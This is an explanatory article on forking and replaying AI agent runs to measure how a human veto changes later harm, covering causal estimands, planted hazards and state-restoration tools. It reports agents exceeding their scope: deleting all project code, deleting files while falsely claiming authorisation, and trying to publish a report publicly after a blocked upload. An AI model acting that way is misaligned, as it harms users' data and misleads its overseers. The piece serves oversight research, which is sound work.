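# Forking and replaying AI agent runs to measure what an intervention changes

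## Why two runs stop being comparable after an early intervention

Forking and replay are methods for running controlled experiments on AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task one action at a time. An experimenter saves the state of an agent's work partway through, continues from that state in two or more ways, and compares the results. When a person stops or corrects an agent early in a task, the rest of the task may change, including the agent's opportunities to do damage. After a few steps, the supervised and unsupervised agents no longer face the same files or errors, so a comparison of their behavior partly reflects the difference in their situations.

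### The parts of an agent run

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a surrounding program, the harness, turns it into an agent. The harness sends the model the user's instructions and descriptions of the available tools, such as a file editor or a shell for typing commands. The model replies with a structured request, known as a tool call. The harness executes the call and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the task finishes or the user ends the session, sometimes after hundreds of rounds. The calls act on an environment, such as files, databases, mailboxes or other machines. At each round, the model receives its history, which consists of the instructions, its own earlier actions and their results. The full sequence of actions and observations in one run is a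 trajectory, which the AI company Anthropic also calls a transcript or trace in its definitions for agent evaluations.

When an agent is left alone, the harness executes each call as it comes, but a person guiding the agent step by step can act before a call is executed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a person reviewing and steering the agent's actions throughout the run. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists more limited forms of oversight: previewing the plan before anything consequential happens, confirming a risky step, and pausing the agent or taking over. An intervention is anything that somebody does to the run from outside at a given step, such as giving advice, replacing an action or handing over control. A veto is an intervention that blocks a proposed action and then lets the agent continue.

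According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. A run with these prompts therefore proceeds mostly as it would without guidance, except that it pauses for approval. Most of any difference the prompts make has to come from the few refusals and what follows them.

A refusal matters because of the harm it prevents or causes. A side effect, in the sense relevant to safety, is a harmful change to the world that is not part of the task. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) gives deleting unrelated files and weakening access controls as examples, and distinguishes them from cases in which a user requests harm or an attacker manipulates the agent. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives a formal test for which actions can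 have lasting consequences. The action must leave some designated external state, such as a database or a production system, different from what it would have been if the agent had done nothing, and the agent must be unable to reverse the change freely and immediately.

Agents do cause side effects during ordinary tasks. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks, 15.2% of 2,211 runs by eleven models contained an unauthorised action, as did 12.8% of the runs that reached the user's goal. Every task in the benchmark contains a trap, so these figures don't estimate how often agents go wrong in general. Zhong and colleagues examine 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 50 of these, the model understood the task but widened its scope; one agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code.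 The total number of runs behind these reports is unknown, so they establish only that such misuse happens, not how often.

### One refusal on a shared server

Suppose a user asks an agent to free space on a server that several teams share. The agent lists the largest folders and proposes deleting one. If nobody intervenes, it deletes the folder, reports the space gained and stops. If a person rejects the deletion, the disk is still full, so the agent looks through old logs, another team's backups and a directory of half-finished experiments. Each of these places creates a harm opportunity, a point in the run at which the agent could cause a given side effect, and the agent reaches it only because the person intervened.

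The steps up to the proposal, which both versions of the story share, are the prefix. The proposal is the fork, the step at which an experimenter restores one saved state and continues the run in two or more ways. Each way of continuing is a branch, in this case *allow* or *veto*. A language model picks its output partly at random, so a branch can unfold differently every time. One sampled run of a branch from the fork to the end is a continuation. In log replay, by contrast, the experimenter feeds an agent the recorded observations of an earlier run in place of a live environment. Its weakness is that the log contains only what the earlier run observed. In the server example, a log of the run in which the deletion went through doesn't show what the backup directory contained, because the agent never opened it.

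The veto could lower or raise the harm. If the folder held the only copy of somebody's results, the veto saved them, though the agent's search afterward may or may not have done other harm. If the folder was a stale cache, the veto saved nothing and led the agent into the backups. The person vetoing the action often cannot know which case applies, so a refusal that looks prudent at the time can still increase the harm by the end of the run.

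The events in the story are plausible. In a test case from *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a user asks only which old files look unused and what would free the most space. The agent compares the candidates, then deletes the largest, falsely claiming that the user had authorised it. Something similar to the detour has also happened in practice. Anthropic reports that when an upload to an internal drive failed, its agent tried to publish the same report to a public code-sharing site, and an automatic check blocked the attempt. A technical fault, rather than a person, had stopped the upload, but the agent's second choice was much worse than its first. Not every denial leads an agent to try something different. In the tests in *LEANGUARD* (2026), agents that got no explanation often retried the same call.

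*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an intervention changes the later states and actions, and also how many more chances to intervene the run will contain. The intervention's effect therefore also depends on what the overseer does at those later points. After the veto, the seventh step of the guided run has no natural counterpart in the unguided run, which may not have a seventh step.

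### What separate complete runs can show

The straightforward way to study guidance is a randomised trial on whole runs. An experimenter starts the same task from the beginning many times, randomly assigns each run to receive guidance or not, and counts the harm at the end. Because the groups differ only by random assignment, the difference in average harm is the overall effect of guidance, including both the harm that refusals prevented and the harm that arose on the detours. An organisation choosing between supervising its agents and leaving them alone needs that number and perhaps no other. The runs drift apart, but this isn't a problem for that decision because the drift is part of what guidance does.

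Random assignment is essential. Anthropic compared sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. It found harmful actions of production-level severity that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, against 2.4% of those in which an automatic classifier did the blocking. Nobody assigned the sessions to a mode at random. Users who keep manual approval on may also be users who work close to production systems, and the comparison included only sessions that had already looked suspicious. The gap may therefore reflect the difference in oversight, differences between the two groups of sessions, or both.

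Even with random assignment, the trial leaves much unknown about the effect of a single refusal. A guided run may contain several interventions, and the trial measures only their combined effect on harm. The refusal at the folder may have prevented all the harm and three later refusals none, or the reverse, and the totals would look the same. An experimenter could limit the guidance to one veto, say at the first proposed deletion, but the result would still be an average over runs that reached the proposal by different routes or never reached it.

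Readers also can't tell from the total whether the agent's behaviour changed or only its circumstances. The refusal enters the agent's history and may make it more careful, so that it asks before deleting the same backups it would otherwise have deleted without asking. Or the agent may be just as careless as before but encounter different files. These effects can cancel out. If guided agents become more cautious but end up in more dangerous situations, the trial may find no difference in harm, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the guidance had changed nothing.

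Measuring harm per opportunity, such as how often agents that reach somebody's backups delete them, doesn't isolate the effect of the guidance. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but not at opportunities that the guidance itself helped to create. On the server, an unguided agent reaches the backups only when the first deletion has freed too little space, whereas a guided agent may reach them because a person said no. The groups therefore differ in the state of their disks as well as in guidance, and either could cause a difference in the deletion rate.

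Comparing one guided run with one unguided run is also unreliable because runs differ by chance. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. The runs diverged even though nobody intervened, and 60% of first divergences fell within the first two steps. However, even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, which left little room for a late divergence. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports far fewer early divergences. Across four models, 18.8% of tasks diverged by the second step, though the share was about half for Llama, the least consistent model. It also reports that longer paths were associated with more distinct sequences of actions, which is more relevant to long tasks. Two long runs of the same agent may well differ before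 anyone intervenes, so comparing a single pair gives poor evidence of what a veto changed.

### Why a finished transcript does not settle it

Reading the transcript of the guided run can't establish whether the agent would have reached the backups anyway, because the folder was too small to solve the problem. The transcript records the veto, then the search, then the loss of the backups, but only for the run that took place. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a judge who assigns a label by reading a completed transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They propose that researchers run the alternative from a restored state, with a measured check on the restoration, instead of inferring what would have happened.

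Counting over many transcripts does not solve this problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined ActBench, a corpus of 24,000 agent runs, to find out through which channel harmful content led agents into unsafe actions. Responses from services carried the content in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but services were also the channel in 84.6% of the labelled test tasks, so the first figure reflects the mix of tasks rather than a tendency of the agents.

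Counts of blocked actions need the same caution. *POLAR* (2026), a study of a guardrail for tool-calling agents, reports 1,745 blocked decisions but notes that such counts alone do not show that any harm was prevented. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under strict security policies. On the tasks that the policies affected, failing runs had 2.7 times as many blocked actions as passing runs. Blocks may make agents fail, or agents that are already failing may try more things and so get blocked more often. *Permission Denied* therefore rightly presents the figures only as associations.

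In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) studied two agents simple enough to understand completely. Each agent fetched a reward pill from one end of a T-shaped maze. The type of floor, grass or sand, always indicated which side the pill was on. Both agents went to the correct side at least 98% of the time, so an observer could barely tell them apart. When the researchers moved the pill independently of the floor, one agent kept finding it, but the other chose the correct side only about half the time because it had been following the floor.

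In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a transcript shows where a run went wrong. They restarted a coding agent many times from intermediate steps of 47 failed runs to measure how its chance of success changed along the way. Four language models read the same transcripts and marked the first mistake. For 66% of their labels, the agent's chance of success did not fall at the marked step, and only 7 of 188 answers named the step where it fell most. Two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator did little better than the models, since the chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 human-marked steps that the researchers tested.

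The figure of 7 in 188 is somewhat uncertain because Shen and colleagues confirmed the location of the largest drop with their full number of samples in only 13 of the 47 runs. The 66% is more reliable because it rests on restarts from just before and just after the marked steps. In both cases the outcome was a failed coding task, not harm to anyone's files. But there is little reason to expect readers to do better with harm, since those transcripts also don't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

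### Four families of design and their ancestry

Four kinds of experiment try to supply the missing path or do without it. Forked runs restore one saved state and continue it under different interventions. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026), for example, compares continuing, intervening and quitting from the same prefix. Counterfactual rollouts after a veto let the blocked action go ahead in a sandbox or simulator, so that researchers can see what the veto prevented or provoked. Log replay gives an agent the stored observations from an earlier run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a related method, resampling one step of a recorded run and measuring how the outcomes shift. Sawarni and colleagues randomise within live runs, choosing at random whether to intervene at each eligible step, without restoring a saved state.

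These methods predate language models. Programmers record a program's execution so they can rerun it exactly and look for a bug, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite 2017 work by O'Callahan and colleagues on such record-and-replay debugging as a precedent for research on agents. They also cite Law's textbook for the practice, used in simulation experiments, of giving two variants of a system the same random draws so that chance differences partly cancel. Déletang and colleagues already had a simulator that could rewind an agent's run, change its random seed and start a new branch from a shared root. The statistical methods come from causal inference for sequences of treatments, where each treatment can change the patient's condition before the next. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) takes its framework from Rubin (1974) and Robins (1986), in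 which every possible sequence of treatments has its own hypothetical results. In a trial that randomises the same person repeatedly, the effect at one decision point then depends on the rule the trial used to assign earlier treatments.

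## What a comparison from a shared prefix can estimate

When an experimenter forks a run, both branches start with the same task, files, and record of earlier actions and results. If the restored state is the same, nothing before the fork can cause a systematic difference between the branches. After the fork, the branches can differ because of the intervention, but also because of chance in the model's output, tool failures or other people's changes to the files.

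### The total effect from the fork

Let h stand for the prefix and Y for the harm done from the fork to the end of the run, for example the number of folders wrongly deleted. The total effect from the fork is the difference in expected harm between the branches:

τ(h) = E[Y | intervene, h] − E[Y | continue, h]

Here E is the average over all the continuations a branch could produce from that prefix. Experimenters estimate this average by running several continuations. "Continue" means letting the agent's proposed action go ahead. A negative τ(h) means the intervention reduces harm.

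*Calibration Is Not Control* uses the same difference but measures the usefulness of the outcome, minus costs, instead of harm. It also explains why predicting failure can't replace this comparison. Two prefixes can have the same risk of failure if the agent continues, even though handing over to a stronger agent would rescue only one of the runs. The same holds for harm, because the danger of leaving the agent alone is only the second term of the formula. If an agent has already started a deletion script in the background, the danger is high, but vetoing its next command won't lower it.

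Harm from the fork onward has two parts, the harm that the proposed action does and the harm that comes later:

Y = Y_fork + Y_later, and so τ(h) = τ_fork(h) + τ_later(h)

A veto sets Y_fork to zero, so τ_fork(h) can only be zero or negative. The later part of the effect can have either sign. The boundary between the two parts is sometimes a matter of convention, as when a deletion breaks a job that runs overnight. Experimenters should choose the convention in advance, but the total effect doesn't depend on it.

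Medical statisticians have studied a similar problem with harms that can happen to the same patient repeatedly. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* (Janvin, Young and colleagues, 2023) discusses a trial in which intensive treatment for high blood pressure increased the expected number of acute kidney injuries but lowered mortality. Patients who live longer have more time to develop kidney injuries, so the treatment might have raised the count only by keeping people alive. The increase is still an effect of the treatment, called the total effect, but measuring it doesn't show how the treatment produced it. A veto can likewise increase later harm merely by keeping the agent searching for longer.

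### A constructed example

In this invented example, an experimenter takes 100 prefixes from the shared server described earlier, each ending with a proposal to delete a folder, and continues each one once with the deletion permitted and once with it vetoed. Later opportunities for harm are either low-risk, such as deleting old logs, or high-risk, such as deleting another team's backups.

| | Allow | Veto |
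|---|---|---|
| Harms at the fork | 40 | 0 |
| Later low-risk opportunities | 40 | 60 |
| Harms at low-risk opportunities | 4 (10%) | 3 (5%) |
| Later high-risk opportunities | 10 | 90 |
| Harms at high-risk opportunities | 6 (60%) | 27 (30%) |
| All later opportunities | 50 | 150 |
| All later harms | 10 (20%) | 30 (20%) |
| Total harms | 50 | 30 |

The veto stops 40 harms and adds 20, so the total falls from 50 to 30. Averaged over the prefixes, τ is −0.2 harms per prefix, the sum of −0.4 at the fork and +0.2 later. Counting only the harmful deletions that the veto blocked would give twice its real benefit, while someone who counted only the harms after the fork would see them triple and might conclude that the veto was a mistake.

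The average also hides differences between prefixes. Suppose the later harms are spread evenly over the 100 prefixes. In the 40 prefixes where the folder matters, the veto prevents one harm and adds 0.2 later harms on average, so τ(h) is −0.8. In the other 60 it prevents nothing, so τ(h) is +0.2. Vetoing every deletion therefore causes less total harm than allowing every deletion, even though it increases harm in most prefixes. A reviewer who could recognise the 40 dangerous proposals and veto only those would reduce the total to 18.

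### Harm per opportunity

In the example, agents do harm at 20% of later opportunities in both branches. It would be natural to conclude that the veto left the agents' behaviour unchanged and merely gave them more chances to go wrong. But within each type of opportunity the rate halved. The overall rate stayed the same because the mix changed. High-risk opportunities make up a fifth of the total after permission and three fifths after a veto:

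Allow: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%

Veto: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%

The overall rate can legitimately be used to compare the branches as wholes, because both the harms and the opportunities come from the same 100 prefixes in each branch. Janvin and colleagues examine similar ratios, such as the expected number of kidney injuries divided by the expected time alive. They object that such a ratio can't show how a treatment works, that it gives the two quantities an implicit and debatable weighting, and that it contains less information than the two quantities reported separately. In the server example, the ratio is the same in both branches even though opportunities and later harms both triple. Experimenters should therefore report both counts.

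The ratio does not isolate the veto's effect on what an agent does when it meets an opportunity, because the veto also affected which opportunities arose. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) state the general rule, which they credit to Rosenbaum (1984). Comparing groups at the same observed value of an intermediate variable has no valid causal interpretation unless that variable is as good as randomised, given the treatment and the characteristics measured beforehand.

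The table also doesn't show how much of the change in later harm came from extra opportunities and how much from lower rates, because the split depends on which change is applied first. Suppose the opportunities change first. At the allow branch's rates, the veto branch's opportunities would have produced 60 harms (60 × 10% + 90 × 60%), so the extra opportunities raised later harm from 10 to 60 and the lower rates then cut it to 30. If the rates change first, the allow branch's opportunities would have produced 5 harms at the veto branch's rates (40 × 5% + 10 × 30%), and the extra opportunities then raised that to 30. The lower rates prevent 30 harms in the first calculation and 5 in the second. Both calculations also assume that a rate observed at one set of opportunities would have applied to another set.

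### Opportunities reached in both branches

A well-known medical problem has the same structure. Researchers want to know how a drug affects patients' quality of life after two years, but some patients die before then, leaving no quality of life to measure. Statisticians call this truncation by death. *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002) proposed a general way to handle variables that a treatment may have changed. Here, it groups patients by whether they would survive with the treatment and whether they would survive without it, rather than by whether they actually survived. The treatment determines which of the two outcomes occurs but can't change the pair, so a comparison of treated and untreated patients within one of these groups, called principal strata, is causal.

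Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, gives a hypothetical population to show how much this matters:

| Share of patients | Survive if treated | Survive if untreated | Quality of life if treated | Quality of life if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | yes | yes | 900 | 700 |
| 40% | yes | no | 600 | undefined |
| 20% | no | yes | undefined | 800 |
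| 20% | no | no | undefined | undefined |

Only patients who would survive with or without the drug have a quality-of-life score under both conditions, and the drug raises that score by 200 points. In a randomised trial, however, a third of the treated survivors are these patients and two thirds are people the drug saved, so the treated survivors average 700. The untreated survivors average 750, because half of them are relatively healthy people the drug would have killed. A researcher who compared the two averages would conclude that the drug lowers quality of life by 50 points.

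Prefixes on the server fall into the same four groups: those from which the agent would reach the backups in both branches, only after a veto, only after permission, or in neither branch. Asking whether a veto makes the agent treat the backups more carefully is meaningful only for prefixes from which it would reach them in both branches.

The total effect doesn't have this problem. An agent that never opens the backups does them no harm, so zero is the correct value for its run. Janvin and colleagues draw the same distinction in medicine, where a patient who has died suffers no further kidney injuries but has no quality of life to record. An experimenter can therefore average τ(h) over all prefixes and ignore principal strata, which matter only for questions about how the agent behaves once it has reached an opportunity.

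### Why comparing like with like can still mislead

Comparing opportunities within each risk level accounts for the changing mix of low and high risk, but opportunities at the same level can still differ. In the constructed example, the rates at both levels halve. However, the 10 high-risk opportunities after permission are not the same as the 90 after a veto, and the 90 may be easier to handle.

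Suppose some backup folders carry a clear warning and others don't. In both branches, agents wrongly delete 20% of the marked folders they meet and 70% of the unmarked ones. After permission, they meet 2 marked and 8 unmarked folders, so the expected number of harms is 0.4 + 5.6 = 6. After a veto, they meet 72 marked and 18 unmarked folders, so the expected number is 14.4 + 12.6 = 27. These totals match the table. The harm rate per folder falls from 60% to 30%, although the agents are no more careful after a veto. A similar hidden split could explain the low-risk figures.

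Recording whether folders are marked would solve this case, but other differences might remain. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, show that when age affects both survival and quality of life, a comparison of survivors can stay non-causal even within an age group. Some younger patients survive only if they receive the treatment, so they contribute only to the treated average. Similarly, some prefixes lead to marked backups only after a veto, so they contribute to only one side of the comparison.

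A prefix may lead to an opportunity of a given type in both branches or in only one. A within-type comparison is causal only if the agent would act similarly at that opportunity in both groups of prefixes. Forking doesn't guarantee this, because it makes the agents alike at the fork, but which runs reach the opportunity is determined afterwards.

### Can anyone observe the groups?

The usual objection to principal strata is that nobody knows who belongs to them, because each patient receives only one of the treatments and researchers never see both outcomes. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, which concerns trials of online therapies, warns that assigning people to a stratum requires untestable assumptions. Janvin and colleagues add that the group of interest may be small or may not exist. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing,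 Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* cites a more practical objection from Stensrud and Dukes, that doctors can't observe the strata when they choose a treatment. Similarly, a person deciding whether to veto a deletion doesn't know which places the agent would reach whether or not they veto it.

Assumptions can narrow the possibilities. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* assumes monotonicity, meaning that the treatment never reduces anyone's survival. Anyone who survives without treatment would then also have survived with it. The treated survivors are still a mixture of people who would have survived anyway and people who survived only because of the treatment. For agents, the equivalent assumption is that a veto never stops an agent from reaching backups it would otherwise have reached. That is doubtful, because a refused agent may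 stop and ask the user what to do.

A false assumption can narrow the estimated range so that it excludes the true effect. In Rubin's example, the trial data alone place the effect on those who would survive either way between −200 and +200. Monotonicity is false in that population, and imposing it narrows the range to between −150 and 0, although the true effect is +200.

Experimenters with forked runs have an advantage over doctors because they can run both branches from the same prefix, but the outcome of each branch still depends on chance. Suppose that from one prefix the agent reaches the backups in 60% of continuations after permission and in 70% after a veto. The share of cases in which it would reach them under both conditions could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, depending on how one pairs the continuations. Common random numbers fix a pairing, but which cases count as reaching the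 backups in both branches then depends on the pairing chosen.

At some prefixes, the agent reaches the same backups in practically every continuation of both branches. There is then almost no selection, and the experimenter can compare its behaviour there directly. Rubin also gives an extended version of his example in which patients' quality of life before treatment predicts their stratum almost perfectly, which lets researchers recover the true effect. In a forked run, the experimenter can use the whole prefix to make such predictions.

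### Planted hazards

Experimenters can also decide in advance where an opportunity will be by planting a hazard in the test environment. They then sort every continuation into three categories: the agent did not reach the hazard, reached it and avoided harm, or reached it and did harm. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes hazards suited to this kind of scoring. In one of them, text that the agent reads prompts it to change something in an app unrelated to its task. The agent may open and read the app without penalty, but an attempt to write to it counts as a failure. The designers require that the agent can find this text with the tools it has, has some reason to act on it, and already has the information it needs to decline.

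Some safety scores merge two of the three categories. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) trains agents that operate computers through the screen, and gives a run full marks for safety if no forbidden event occurs at any step. An agent that never opened the backups gets the same safety mark as one that opened them, saw whose they were and left them alone. The paper multiplies the safety mark by a mark for completing the task, so an agent can't earn full credit by giving up. But if both agents finish the task, they still get the same score.

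Three-way scoring lets experimenters report separately how often each branch reaches the hazard and how often harm follows. They can also count the pairs of continuations in which both agents reached it. However, an agent may not find a hazard even when it is able to, so the selection problem remains unless nearly every continuation reaches the hazard.

To remove it, the experimenter can put the hazard where every continuation will encounter it, for instance in a folder that the agent must open to finish the task. The comparison then estimates what statisticians call a controlled direct effect, the effect of a treatment with the intermediate variable held at a chosen value. Janvin and colleagues are wary of such effects in medicine because no feasible intervention could prevent every death, but an experimenter can easily place a folder in an agent's path. The forced encounter leaves out the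 veto's influence on where the agent goes. In the constructed example, all the added harm came from the extra opportunities that this influence created.

Three-way scoring also depends on detecting whether an agent reached the hazard. In their study of the ActBench corpus, Pakhomov and Nijkamp could recover the agent's first exposure to harmful content in 96.65% of cases when the content came from a service response, but in only 69.31% when it came from local files, memory or tool descriptions. An unrecorded exposure looks like a hazard the agent never reached. If harmless encounters go unrecorded more often than harmful ones, the measured rate of harm per encounter will be too high.

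Planted hazards can reveal only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) observes that side effects, such as adding unrequested items to a shopping cart, often can't be anticipated before an agent attempts the task, so it recommends a separate search for them in the finished trajectory. An experimenter who wants to estimate τ(h) for all harm needs to run such a search in both branches, whether or not hazards were planted.

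### What happens after the first intervention

So far, "intervene" has referred only to the fork. But τ(h) has no definite value until the experimenter also specifies what the overseer does afterwards. Sawarni and colleagues make this explicit. Let Y(1; π) be the outcome if the overseer intervenes at the fork and then follows a rule π for the rest of the run, and Y(0; π) the outcome if the overseer lets the proposed action through and then follows the same rule. They call the difference the blip effect:

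b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | h]

If π is "never intervene again", the formula gives the effect of a single intervention. In the constructed example this was −0.2 harms per prefix, assuming nobody watched the agents after the fork. Suppose instead that a reviewer stays on and prevents half the later harms in both branches without causing new detours. Total harm is 45 after permission and 15 after a veto, so the effect of the same veto grows to −0.3. The veto looks better because the reviewer prevents some of the harm on the detour that the veto caused. Two experiments that fork the same prefixes and impose the same veto can therefore correctly report different effects if oversight after the fork differs.

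A company deciding whether to require approval for every deletion needs to know the effect of a standing rule. That effect is the expected harm when the overseer follows the rule throughout the run, minus the expected harm when nobody ever intervenes. Sawarni and colleagues point out that you generally can't calculate it by adding up the effects of single interventions, because each intervention changes which later ones are possible.

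Suppose an agent proposes to delete the only copy of somebody's results and, after a refusal, proposes it once more. A single veto doesn't change the final harm, because the second attempt succeeds, but a rule of vetoing every such deletion saves the results. An experimenter who measured single vetoes in unguided runs and added up their effects would get zero, because the second attempt never occurs in an unguided run. Averaging over prefixes from unguided runs has the same problem, since those prefixes contain no earlier refusals and can't show what a veto does to an agent that has already had several.

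### Changing only what the agent is shown

A veto leaves the folder on the disk and adds a refusal to the agent's history. To study the effect of the refusal alone, an experimenter can restore the same files in both branches and change only the text that the agent receives. For example, after blocking the deletion in both branches, the experimenter could tell one agent that a person refused and the other that a technical fault prevented it. The difference in later harm is then the effect of being told that a person refused.

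Pakhomov and Nijkamp classify this as a controlled direct effect of what the agent sees, given the world as it is at the fork. The two worlds can diverge after the fork because the agent acts on what it reads. In *CG-World*, a dataset of computer-generated scenes (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, changes to the observation, such as camera angle or lighting, do not alter the underlying sequence of events.

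Janvin and colleagues discuss separating the parts of a treatment by giving patients each part with and without the other. Applying this to the veto produces four branches. The deletion either happens or doesn't, and in each case the agent is told either that it succeeded or that a person refused it. Two of these are the ordinary allow and veto branches. The other two would help separate the effect of a full disk from the effect of a refusal, but they require lying to the agent. For example, it may be told that the folder is gone and then find it in the next listing.

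Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn about a similar mismatch, where experimenters repair an agent's history but leave the damage in its environment. Such combinations don't arise in ordinary runs, so any change in behaviour may be a reaction to the contradiction between history and environment. Comparing a refusal with a technical fault is safer in this respect, because the folder still exists in both branches.

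## Restoring the same state for both branches

All the comparisons so far assume that both branches begin in the same state. If the veto branch starts with an expired login and the allow branch doesn't, any harm the expired login causes counts toward τ(h), and the experimenter will wrongly attribute it to the veto.

### What has to match

Both branches have to start with the same files, including installed packages and temporary files, and the same databases. The state of running programs has to match too, because they hold information in memory that is never written to disk. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University that builds tools for branching agent environments, found that the terminal was more important than it had expected. Agents often run a series of shell commands, each of which depends on the current directory, the variables set earlier and the jobs running in the background.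 If an agent moved into a scratch directory before the fork but the restored terminal opens in the parent directory, the same deletion command would remove different files.

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* that files and running programs must be restored together. If only the files are restored, a running program still has contents in memory that are no longer on disk. Restoring only the program makes it resume work on files that have changed since its state was saved.

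The agent also has its own state, which includes its message history and any notes it keeps. *WhatIf* (2026), a platform for simulating many language-model agents at once, saves the agents' prompt histories, positions, decisions and several internal counters.

Other parts of the state are easier to overlook. A program usually draws random numbers from a long sequence determined by a starting value, the seed, so the state includes the program's position in that sequence. The state also includes the clock. If an agent searches for files that nobody has opened in thirty days, a branch that runs a week later gets a different list.

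Caches can make a restoration fail silently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored the database files of AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, from a copy. The simulator kept using database engines already loaded in memory, so the copy had no effect, and no error appeared. They found the problem only because they compared the restored contents with the original. In an experiment on harm, such a fault could carry deletions from one branch into the next.

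The physics simulator Interphyre gives a clear example of a hidden variable. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) presents it as an environment where an agent solves puzzles with balls and bars. Many puzzles count as solved only after two objects have touched for a set time, such as three seconds. Suppose an experimenter saves only the position and velocity of every object when a ball has been touching the ground for two seconds. The original run succeeds one second later. If the restored run starts its contact counter at zero, the ball needs three more seconds and may roll away first. The two runs look identical at the fork, but one can succeed and the other fail without any intervention. Interphyre's snapshots therefore include the contact counters. Ordinary software has similar counters, such as the number of failed logins before an account locks.

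### Saving the state or repeating the steps

An experimenter can reach the fork by saving a snapshot and restoring it, or by executing the recorded prefix again in a fresh environment.

Dong and colleagues describe the first method. Their tool waits until the agent has finished an action and no file is half-written. At that point it captures the files and the memory of the running process, and it makes the snapshot available only once both parts are complete. To restore the snapshot, the tool stops the current process, switches the files back and only then lets the restored process continue. The experimenter can restore the snapshot once for each continuation.

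A snapshot preserves only what its designers chose to include. An omission may cause no error, as with the contact counters, so it can go unnoticed until the restored run behaves differently.

To re-execute a prefix, the experimenter starts a clean copy of the environment and repeats the recorded actions in order, without calling the model. The agent then receives the recorded history and continues from the fork. This requires no snapshot software, and it rebuilds even variables that nobody thought to save, provided the same actions always produce the same results. But a download may fetch a newer version of a package, and a colleague may have changed a shared file since the original run. Actions with outside effects also happen again, so an e-mail in the prefix is sent a second time.

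Re-execution takes longer as the prefix grows. In Dong and colleagues' tests on coding tasks, returning to an earlier point this way took an average of 14.2 seconds. Repeating the actions took 51% of that time, and restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took 45%.

Experimenters also need to check that repeating the steps produced the same state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examine a study by Min and colleagues that compared longer and shorter versions of an agent's history at 590 points in AppWorld runs. Min and colleagues re-executed the steps before each point because AppWorld's save function did not preserve everything. They verified that both branches had used the same recorded code, but not that the code had produced the same state. The states may well have matched, since Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no mismatches in their own short tests of AppWorld.

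Having the agent redo the early work is not a substitute for either method. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) made a coding agent recover from failures on 12 tasks, sometimes from a saved checkpoint and sometimes from an earlier state. The first checkpoint preserved 156.5 seconds of work but saved only 100 seconds. A second checkpoint, one step later, preserved 41.8 seconds of work and saved essentially nothing. They conclude that an agent restarted from an earlier state works out a new solution instead of repeating its earlier steps. An experimenter who reached a fork this way would therefore be comparing runs with different prefixes.

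### Tools for branching

DAPLab's StateFork gives experimenters one set of commands for creating, saving and restoring an environment, whichever underlying mechanism they use. It supports Docker and Podman, which run programs in isolated containers, and CRIU, which saves running Linux processes. It also supports gVisor, virtual machines and DAPLab's own system, Waypoint.

Saving a Docker container keeps its files but loses running services, background jobs and the state of the terminal. A virtual machine snapshot captures the whole simulated computer, but it is larger and slower. Waypoint saves the files, the processes and the terminal session together.

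DAPLab compared some of these mechanisms by letting an agent search for solutions to terminal tasks, returning to intermediate states to try alternatives. As a baseline, 20 fresh attempts per task took more than two hours and stayed below 30% accuracy. With Waypoint, the search matched that accuracy in less than ten minutes. The search did worse with a version of Podman that restored files and memory but not the terminal. DAPLab attributes this to slower checkpoints and to the missing terminal state confusing the agent. The comparison does not separate these two causes, and DAPLab developed Waypoint. Still, the result gives some reason to think that an incomplete restoration can change what an agent does.

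Yu, Chong and colleagues (2026) designed Shepherd for agents that supervise other agents. It records a run as a branching history, similar to the version histories that programmers keep for code. A fork copies the agent's files, processes and settings in one step. Shepherd and DeltaBox both let branches share unchanged data and store only what is new or altered. This works well because agents change little at each step. In the runs that Dong and colleagues analysed, an average step altered about 0.005% of the file data and 12% of the process memory.

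The table gives average times. Yu and colleagues measured theirs on a 5.8-gigabyte environment.

| Measured by | Method | Save or fork | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |
| Dong and colleagues | E2B (whole virtual machine) | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| Dong and colleagues | CubeSandbox (whole virtual machine) | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
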